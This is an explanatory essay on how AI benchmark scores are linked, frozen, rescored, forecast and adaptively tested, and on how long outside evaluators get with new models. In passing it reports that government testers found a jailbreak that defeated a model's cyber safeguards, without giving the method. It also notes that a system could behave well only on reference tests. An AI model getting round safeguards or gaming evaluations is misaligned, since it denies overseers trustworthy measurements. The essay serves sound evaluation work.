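Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark much as item response theory treats a question. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which plays the role of discrimination, and each model has one capability value:

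*Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

The researchers first removed any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A program then started with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusted them, along with the slopes, to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, which leaves the scale undefined. The researchers defined it by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65.

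Every model with results on two benchmarks helps to link them. The method can therefore place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models connect them. It can also cover years of progress in which harder benchmarks replaced easy ones that had become useless.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 264 models, uses the same formula. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no margin of error by definition, and any other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The current version calculates a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark instead of one best fit, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

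Two of the benchmarks happen to have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, and very different slopes:

| Capability on Epoch's index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A score of 60% on WeirdML would put a model at about 150 on the common scale, while 60% on ARC-AGI would put it at about 147. Converting one benchmark's percentage directly into the other's would be wrong almost everywhere except near the middle.

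Epoch also adjusts the scores before fitting them. On multiple-choice tests, it rescales them so that random guessing counts as zero. Because 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the old FrontierMath had errors, Epoch treats 57% as the maximum score there, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. Some errors don't affect whether an answer is marked correct, so this correction can make models look better than they are.

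When a model has results at several effort settings or from several hosts, Epoch AI keeps the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This favours models that people have tested in more configurations.

### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe a model, and chose one for simplicity. Their method predicts most benchmark scores reasonably well, but some errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the researchers, but the code is public, so readers can check the pattern.

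A new form of a rotating test can easily contain a different mix of subjects. If form B has more programming than form A, a Claude anchor will make B look too easy, and a Gemini anchor may make it look too hard. The evaluator can reduce this error by keeping each subject's share fixed and using anchors from several developers.

The forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities instead of one, partly because benchmarks that are trivial for people and hard for AI don't fit a single order of difficulty. Estimating four abilities takes far more data, which makes it impractical for an evaluator with a hundred questions and a few anchors. That evaluator can instead report a separate score for each main subject and treat the overall link between tests as approximate.

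Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them. Near zero, a large difference in ability produces almost no difference in score. The difficulty estimates should become more reliable once some models score near the middle of the score range.

Related benchmarks can also distort a shared scale. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks, then added copies of existing benchmarks to see how much the ranking would change. With every benchmark weighted equally, models moved by an average of 1.95 places, although the copies contained no new information. When benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight, the average move was 0.63 places.

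Using the full collection of benchmarks instead of a chosen set of ten improved predictions of how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the fit, raising the rank correlation from 0.80 to 0.84. Simply discarding related tests is therefore not the remedy. Still, Epoch's inputs include two versions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld, so results on those kinds of task may have more influence than a reader would expect. For FrontierMath, Epoch uses only the corrected version's score when a model has scores on both versions.

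A model's score on the index can change without a retest, because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. Globaia, a website that charts the results, warns that earlier scores can move by a few points. A client who compares this month's score for a new model with last year's published score for an old one may be using two slightly different scales, so both scores should come from the same edition.

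### Frozen ratings at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis prefers to keep published scores still. AA-Briefcase, its hidden test of office projects, produces Elo ratings, in which only the differences between models have meaning. The firm fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort to a rating of 1000 and calculates every other rating relative to it. When it adds a model to the Intelligence Index, it freezes that model's rating and converts it into points:

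*Points in the index = 15 × (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000*

The result can't fall below 0 or rise above 15. A rating of 1500 adds 7.5 points to a model's total, and another 100 Elo would add 0.75.

If the Elo rating inside a model's total were not frozen, the total could change whenever a new competitor arrived, because new comparisons also alter older ratings. The published Elo rating keeps changing, as Raschka points out in *AA Intelligence Index*, so it may not match the frozen one. The drawback of freezing is that two frozen ratings may come from different dates and different sets of opponents. In September 2026, the firm also replaced the AI models that judge the paired comparisons. A rating frozen before that change is comparable with a later one only if the new judges have similar preferences to the old ones or the firm recalculated the earlier rating.

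The anchor can also change. From June 2026, a rating of 1000 on GDPval-AA, another of the firm's tests, represented human experts. A few months later, the firm redefined the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 1600. Anyone quoting a GDPval-AA rating from that year therefore has to give the version too.

DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone can run that anchor on new tasks for years, whereas GPT-5.5 can be run only while OpenAI or one of its partners offers it. Availability matters less for paired comparisons on unchanged tasks, because the judges need only the files the anchor has already produced.

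Freezing doesn't help when the Artificial Analysis index gets new tests. Version 5 changed most of the tests, and the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis rescored only the newest models on that version, so Globaia stopped using the index for its chart of progress since 2023.

To address this, the firm launched a separate Progress Index together with version 5. IT之家 reports that the index places the main language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale and that its design follows Epoch's. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it in one line as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the firm's own evaluations, and shows the best-scoring effort setting for each model.

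The index's one-line description omits the formula, the anchors and the margin of error. If the index works like Epoch's, it assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, and it needs enough models with results on both old and new tests. One advantage is that the firm ran the evaluations itself, whereas many of Epoch's inputs come from outside sources that used different harnesses. But any bias in the firm's own harness or graders will affect the whole scale.

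### METR's remeasurement of earlier models

In January 2026, METR changed the task suite it uses to estimate models' time horizons. It took a more expensive approach, retesting earlier models on the new suite, and published the results as version 1.1.

Suppose an old model has a time horizon of four hours on the old suite and five hours on the new one, and its replacement has a time horizon of ten hours on the new suite. The time horizon doubled when both models are measured on the new suite, whereas comparing the published figures of four and ten hours would suggest that it grew by a factor of 2.5. Comparing the models on the same suite requires no conversion between suites, so an odd choice of anchors can't distort the result.

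Rerunning old models on the new suite means paying for every run again, and it is possible only while those models are available. If a model is no longer available, its old result has to be linked to the new scale through models that were run on both suites. An improved harness can also raise the old models' scores, so the new scores show what those models can do with today's tools rather than what anyone could get from them at the time.

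METR's calculation resembles item response theory, except that it measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take, rather than estimating it from the models' results. Adding another model therefore doesn't change the earlier models' scores. The method still relies on a single order of difficulty, and it assumes that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models. This can be false for work that is slow for a person but trivial for a computer.

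The same progress also appears as a steady straight line on Epoch's chart but as a steepening curve on METR's, because Epoch's capability scale roughly tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that a model's value on Epoch's scale explains 85% of the variation in that logarithm among models. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on that scale. By the researchers' formula, this makes the time horizon about 7.6 times as long each year, doubling it roughly every four months.

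No single scale shows the true shape of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that if time horizons measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it, but if they measured only its logarithm, the step would be fairly ordinary. Linking can show that one model is ahead of another and whether a gap has widened on a particular scale, but not how much more useful ten extra points will be to a client. Translating the result back into expected scores on tasks the client knows can help with that.

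### When anchors stop working

A leak does the most damage when it exposes the common questions. Suppose an old model solved 60% of the common questions and 60% of form A. A new model is no better, but it has seen the common questions and solves 80% of them. Linking would put its score on form A at 80%. The fresh questions on form B would also look much harder than they are, because a model rated at 80% solved only 60% of them. Every later model that takes form B would therefore get an inflated estimate too.

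An evaluator can check for leaked questions by comparing each question the tests share with the other shared questions. Dhar and colleagues did something similar to find questions whose difficulty had changed in translation. They used the most stable quarter of the questions to align two languages, then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than expected. They also allowed for some of these hundreds of tests looking significant by chance. An evaluator can use the same method to compare two dates instead of two languages. Questions that have become easier only for recent models have probably leaked, so the evaluator should leave them out and recalculate the link between the tests.

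With only 25 common questions and a few models, only a large shift will be visible, so a second group of common questions is worth keeping sealed. If the two groups give clearly different links between the tests' scales, the group with more exposure is more likely to be the problem.

Anchor models with fixed weights can't learn leaked questions, but they do become outdated. On a test of a hundred questions, going from 50 right answers to 51 raises a model's log-odds by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises them by 0.70, so one lucky answer near the top could shift the whole scale. Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. For a hundred-question test, it is safer to keep anchors' scores between about 20% and 80%. When an anchor nears 80%, the evaluator should add a stronger one and run both on the next form.

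Anchors can also favour some of the models under test. To check for this, the evaluator can calculate the link several times, leaving out a different anchor each time. In the earlier example, three anchors used separately might give estimates of 65%, 69% and 73% for the new model's score on form A. With a hundred questions, chance could explain differences of that size, but not estimates of 50% and 85%, which would suggest that the forms test different skills. The evaluator should then look at the subjects separately before publishing a combined score.

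Even good anchors lose accuracy over many rotations, because every link adds error. If an evaluator links each form only to the one before it, using one anchor model per link, the combined standard error after five rotations is about 0.64 in log-odds. A score of 50% on the newest form could correspond to 22% to 78% on the first, even before counting the error in the score itself. With five anchors per link, the range would be 36% to 64%. Running a current model on the original form every year or so gives a direct link to it, as long as that form hasn't leaked.

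### Graders and voters who change their standards

Scores can also drift when the marking changes. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that gradually adds models, used a commercial classifier called the Perspective API to measure how often each model produced toxic text. The company behind the classifier retrained it from time to time, often without telling users, while HELM kept each model's original score.

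For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues ran the saved answers of all 37 models through the newer classifier. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, even though its answers were the same. The scores of recently added models didn't change, so the old ranking had compared models scored by different versions of the classifier, although HELM had been running for only about six months.

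Rescoring only part of the data can also mislead. Pozzobon and colleagues found that the old classifier had rated 21,744 prompts in a widely used collection as toxic, while the new one rated only 11,676 that way. Many studies had kept the old labels for the prompts but used the current classifier for the models' answers. This made models look less toxic than they would have if the same version had scored both. The researchers recommend rescoring every text in a comparison.

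A change of grader doesn't always have a large effect. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grader for three of its tests to GPT-5.6 Luna and updated a fourth test. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Because the firm made both changes at once, these figures give only a rough idea of the new grader's effect. Running the old and new graders on the same saved answers would isolate that effect, and a person could check the answers on which they disagreed.

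People's standards also change, and nobody can repeat last year's vote with the standards voters had then. *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study of Chatbot Arena by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng. They analysed more than 1.2 million votes on 106 models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors to the site compare two anonymous answers and can vote "both are bad". For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or about 21 points over a year.

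Returning visitors became harsher, and people casting their first vote were 11.6 points more critical than first-time voters a year earlier. This suggests that expectations had risen well beyond the site's regular users. The pattern held across languages, levels of difficulty and answer lengths. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, because better models were arriving while voters became stricter. Judging by that share alone, the models would seem to have barely improved.

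The effect on Arena's ratings is probably smaller, since a vote against both answers doesn't favour either model. It matters much more for tests where people judge whether each answer is good enough. The researchers recommend keeping frozen reference models in the pool so that evaluators can measure the change in standards and subtract it.

On a hidden test with human graders, saved answers can also put scores on one scale. The evaluator mixes some of last year's answers into each new batch without marking them as old. Suppose graders accepted 70% of those answers last year and accept 62% of them now. Stricter grading has lowered the log-odds of acceptance by 0.36, so a new model that passes 60% of the time now would have passed about 68% of the time under last year's graders. The saved set should include both good and mediocre answers, because graders may have become stricter about one kind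 and not the other.

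## Estimating a new model's baseline in its first days

Linking tests properly requires several models and often takes several months, but clients want to know about a new model in its first week. By the time a full comparison is ready, the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model. An early estimate therefore has to make the most of a few questions and whatever other results exist.

### How long outside evaluators get

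Most evaluators first reach a model on the day it goes on sale. A few get it earlier by agreement with the developer, and even they have little time. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed, including several for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks:

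| Model | Released | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

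An AI model did much of this research and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The figure for GPT-5 fits Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which puts the longest continuous outside access to that model at two to three weeks. Many developers disclose no testing times, and the list may not be typical of the industry. Still, none of these periods reaches the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk.

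The time available for useful work can also be shorter than the time between getting access to a model and its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting days to test a model instead of the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Testers often share one API endpoint with a cap on requests, so they can reach the cap before their time is up. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

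A few evaluators may soon get more time. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluation, in which the assessors work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously and start with how a company monitors and secures its own use of AI. Assessments of this kind would help answer questions about the company's conduct, but someone advising a buyer will still start work on release day.

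### Testing a system before it is final

Evaluators with early access often test a version that is never released. According to the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5, the two versions SecureBio tested differ slightly from the released one. SecureBio plans to repeat its tests on the released model. The difference between versions can be larger. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its deployment, then received a newer version that did better on cyberattack tasks and was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. The earlier result understated what the newer version could do.

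A late change can also make a test impossible. In six hours of searching, AISI's experts found a jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault, so AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every severe jailbreak its other outside testers had found and verified.

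Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the safeguards are good enough. The complaint is fair as far as access goes, because AISI depended on OpenAI for a working copy of the system. But it isn't evidence that the final safeguards were weak, and it doesn't concern the model's capabilities, which AISI measured in separate tests, partly with a version that refused fewer requests. A report should therefore list the safeguards as "not verified".

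The capability tests were informative but not very precise. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 66.7% (±15.9 points) of single attempts and GPT-5.4 on 52.4% (±19.2). The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 21 tasks. Even a well-funded institute with early access may therefore be unable to tell a model from its predecessor on such a test, which is a good reason to use other evidence too.

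### Forecasting the score from other results

An evaluator can forecast a new model's score before sending it any requests, so the forecast uses up no hidden questions. One method uses the model's scores on other tests. Suppose earlier models' results give the hidden test a difficulty of 146 and a slope of 0.05 on the scale of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. If the new model's public scores place it at 150, its expected log-odds are 0.05 × (150 − 146) = 0.2, which is a score of 55%.

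Another method is to extrapolate from earlier models by the same developer. OpenAI runs its models on 15 simulated network attacks and counts each one as a pass if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 53% of them, GPT-5.3-Codex 80% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 73%. The average gain per release was 10 points, so a simple forecast for GPT-5.5 would have been 83%, but it passed 93%. Two changes, one of them a drop, are a weak basis for an average, but an evaluator seldom has many more earlier models to work with.

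The evaluator can estimate how far off a forecast might be by making one for each earlier model that took the hidden test, using only the results available when that model came out. Suppose the forecasts for five models missed by +9, −6, +11, −4 and −9 points. The square root of the average squared error is about 8 points, which can serve as the standard error of the next forecast, though five models give only a rough figure. Using later results in these trial forecasts would make the error look smaller than it is.

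Published errors from other tests give some idea of the limits, though they are no substitute. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used models' results on one public test to predict their ranks on another test of the same skill. The predicted ranks were off by 8.8 places on average with 50 questions on the first test, and still by 8.6 with 143. Most of the remaining error presumably comes from differences between the tests, which asking more questions on the first one can't remove.

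Forecasts work largely because bigger models tend to do better at almost everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that common statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often measure little more than model size. This suggests that a forecast may capture a model's general strength but miss whatever is unusual about it. A method that kept size separate from ability predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately, but evaluators can't simply apply it to leading commercial models because developers rarely publish their models' sizes.

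A new kind of training can produce that sort of unusual strength. For example, a forecast of Claude Opus 5's result on the Witness puzzles from its record on ARC-AGI-3 would have been much too high. A forecast from a related model can also be too low, as it would have been if GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score had been used to predict GPT-6 Astra's.

Sometimes a new model improves sharply at one skill but not others. On a set of long cyberattack tasks from the security firm Irregular, GPT-5.5's average success rate was 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. On OpenAI's test of debugging research code, GPT-5.5 did not significantly improve on its predecessor. Anyone forecasting the cyber result from the debugging result would have expected almost no change. Contamination is another danger, because if a model has memorised public tests, its predicted score on the hidden test will be too high.

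### Adaptive testing, step by step

For these reasons, a forecast can't replace testing the model itself. It can help with the choice of questions, though, because a question that the model will almost certainly get right, or almost certainly get wrong, is a waste of a request. Adaptive tests, which schools and licensing boards have used for decades, choose each question according to the answers so far. They rely on item response theory. In its two-parameter version, the value of a question for a model with a chance *p* of answering it correctly is its Fisher information:

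*Information = discrimination² × p × (1 − p)*

The test starts with a guess at the model's ability, usually zero, the middle of the scale. Suppose the guess has a standard error of 1, and the first question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. The model answers correctly, which raises the estimate to 0.61 and reduces its standard error to 0.80. The program then compares the remaining questions at the new estimate:

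| Candidate | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.99 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6% | 0.22 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.06 |

The program asks question A, and the model gets it wrong. The estimate drops to 0.15, with a standard error of 0.64. The program repeats these steps until the standard error falls below a limit the evaluator set in advance. For a limit of 0.3, about a dozen questions as good as A would be enough. If the best remaining questions had a discrimination of 1, the test would need more than 40.

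A model that takes an adaptive test gets roughly half of the questions right whatever its ability, because the program keeps matching the difficulty of the questions to its estimate of the model's ability. The share of correct answers is therefore meaningless by itself. To report a percentage, the evaluator uses the final ability estimate to calculate the model's expected score on the whole test.

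Hofmann and colleagues tried adaptive testing on six open models at many points during their training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it gave more valid and steadier results than a random sample of questions fifty times as large. With ten questions per test, it put a model 10.1 places from its actual rank on a second test, compared with 20.0 for a competing way of choosing questions. The gap was much smaller with about a hundred questions, when the two methods were off by 8.7 and 9.8 places.

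Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, tested finished models and let the program decide when to stop, after at least 30 questions and at most 500. These are some of their results:

| Test | Questions used | Average error on the ability scale |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (5,600 questions) | 41 | 0.157 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 |

Most models fall between about −3 and 3 on this scale. For a question whose difficulty matches the model's ability, with a discrimination of 1, an error of 0.157 changes the expected chance of success by about four percentage points. The researchers measured error against their own estimate from the full set of questions, so these figures measure only how well the short test reproduces the long one, including any faults in the long one.

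### Why a hidden test may not suit it

Before an adaptive test can start, it needs estimates of how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Hofmann and colleagues estimated this from the results of 102 models, and Li and colleagues from a pool of more than 3,000. A hidden test that a dozen models have taken provides far fewer results, and sending it to a hundred more would expose every question. If the new model is stronger than every model used for calibration, the question bank may also have few questions hard enough to be informative.

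Adaptive testing also concentrates the risk of leaks on fewer questions. Hofmann and colleagues' program always picks the most informative question, so models of similar ability get nearly the same ones. Suppose ten leading models each answer 40 questions from a bank of 300. Random selection would expose about 228 different questions, most of them to only one or two models. An adaptive test might expose only 60, but most of the ten models would get the best of them. Those questions affect the score most, so a leak would do more damage, and the evaluator would lose its best questions when it replaced them.

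Li and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing at random from the five most informative questions. But their program always starts with the question whose difficulty is closest to zero, so every model receives the same first question. An evaluator could choose the first question at random too, and retire any question once a set number of developers have received it.

Testing can also be slow, because the program has to mark each answer before it chooses the next question. If an agent needs three hours per task, 40 tasks in sequence take five days, whereas a random sample can run all at once if the request limit allows it. Choosing questions in batches of ten is a reasonable compromise.

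A fixed short test avoids the wait. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. But this method also needs results from many earlier models, and every developer sees the same 100 questions.

For a small hidden test, a random sample with a fixed share from each subject is usually better. The evaluator can still cut repeated runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that needs no earlier calibration. It keeps running a test where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the method removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials from an evaluation with 200 questions and ten runs of each. A 57% cut would leave 860 of the 2,000 trials. A 97% cut would leave only 60 trials for 200 questions, which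 is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to keep full coverage of the benchmark.

### Combining the forecast with a short test

Suppose the evaluator has the forecast of 55%, with a standard error of 8 points, and draws 40 of its hundred hidden questions at random. The new model answers 26 correctly, a score of 65% with a standard error of 7.5. If the two errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error:

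*Combined estimate = (55 ÷ 8² + 65 ÷ 7.5²) ÷ (1 ÷ 8² + 1 ÷ 7.5²) = 60%*

*Standard error = 1 ÷ √(1 ÷ 8² + 1 ÷ 7.5²) = 5.5 points*

The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 71%. Without the forecast, the evaluator would have had to expose about 79 questions to get the same precision, almost 40 more than with it.

Before combining the two estimates, the evaluator should check that they are compatible. The standard error of their difference is √(8² + 7.5²), or about 11 points, so a gap of 10 points is unremarkable. A gap of more than about 22 points would suggest that one of the estimates is wrong, or that the model has a strength or weakness its relatives lacked. In that case, the evaluator should read the transcripts and ask the model more questions, because averaging would hide the most interesting result.

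The report should also give the forecast and the test result separately. The forecast pulls each new model's estimate towards the pattern of earlier models, so a series of combined estimates will make progress look smoother than it was. Someone studying the trend should use the test result alone, even though it is less precise.

The interval so far covers only chance and forecasting error. In the first days, the evaluator has probably tried three or four configurations, and a better one could raise the score. This error is one-sided, because further searching can reveal ability the first setups missed but can't undo what the model has already done. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes its measured capability and how fast the leading models appear to improve. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, performance was still rising at limits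 of 50 million tokens per attempt on single tasks and 100 million on simulated networks.

The evaluator should therefore extend only the top of the interval. Suppose that for the last four models, a full search raised the first week's score by 2, 5, 6 and 11 points. Adding 8 points would then be reasonable, giving a range of 50% to 79%. The 8 is a judgement, and another careful evaluator might add 5 or 15. Four earlier models are not a random sample of what a new one might do, and GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness alone. Publishing the interval both with and without the allowance lets readers substitute their own allowance.

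### A completed report entry

An early estimate is safe to use only if readers can see how the evaluator obtained it and when to stop relying on it. Abraham and Bucknall mention two proposed formats for such reports, STREAM for capability evaluations of leading models and Audit Cards for the context of an assessment. For the invented model, a short entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
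| Snapshot | "model-b-2026-11-16", the same name in every request and reply |
| Dates | 17 to 20 November 2026 |
| Host | The developer's own API; fingerprints matched before, during and after the test |
| Settings | Highest effort, default temperature, limit of 64,000 tokens per answer, safeguards on, fallback off |
| Harness | Version 3.2 with the developer's recommended memory settings; no internet |
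| Elicitation spent | One day of two, 4 configurations of 12, $600 of $2,000, all on development questions |
| Questions used | 40 of 100, drawn at random within subjects, one run each; 26 correct, no refusals |
| Grader | A program; a person checked all 14 rejected answers |
| Test alone | 65%, standard error 7.5 points |
| Forecast alone | 55%, standard error 8 points, tested on five earlier models |
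| Combined estimate | 60%, 95% interval 50% to 71% |
| With allowance for untried elicitation | 50% to 79% |
| Expires | When the snapshot is withdrawn, a retest shows a change, or the full test is finished, and on 31 January 2027 at the latest |

The expiry date matters because the other conditions might go unnoticed. A client who opens the report in March will see at once that the figure is out of date, even if the evaluator has moved on to other models. Once the snapshot is gone, the entry is still a valid record of it and can help with forecasts for its successors, but it no longer describes anything a client can use.

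### When a change should prompt a new test

The condition "a retest shows a change" leaves open what should prompt a retest. Laws and codes often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence for the provider:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
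| Drift | Behavioural fingerprints that move past a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computation budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The capability trigger is the most relevant to a baseline, but finding out whether it has been met requires testing the system, and a small test makes the result unreliable. If the threshold is five points and the difference between two runs has a standard error of four, an unchanged model would cross the threshold about 21% of the time, and a model that had really changed by five points would stay under it about half the time.

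Drift takes less effort to detect, but a fingerprint doesn't measure capability. The component trigger would cover changes that the other two miss, such as a new filter for one subject. Outsiders can rarely see inside the system, so this trigger depends on the provider to report its own changes. Either drift or a reported component change gives an evaluator reason to rerun the small set of scored questions before deciding on a full retest.

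Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge other weaknesses. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative, and someone still has to decide which behaviours matter and how much change is acceptable. A provider could keep its system's behaviour steady on the reference tests while that behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would make this harder but not impossible. The proposal also works poorly for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can modify them.

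The triggers can't help an evaluator whose contract forbids benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore recommend legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. They suggest this protection could require evaluators to publish their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude a consultancy that tests models for paying buyers, even though its clients need to know when an estimate has expired as much as anyone does.
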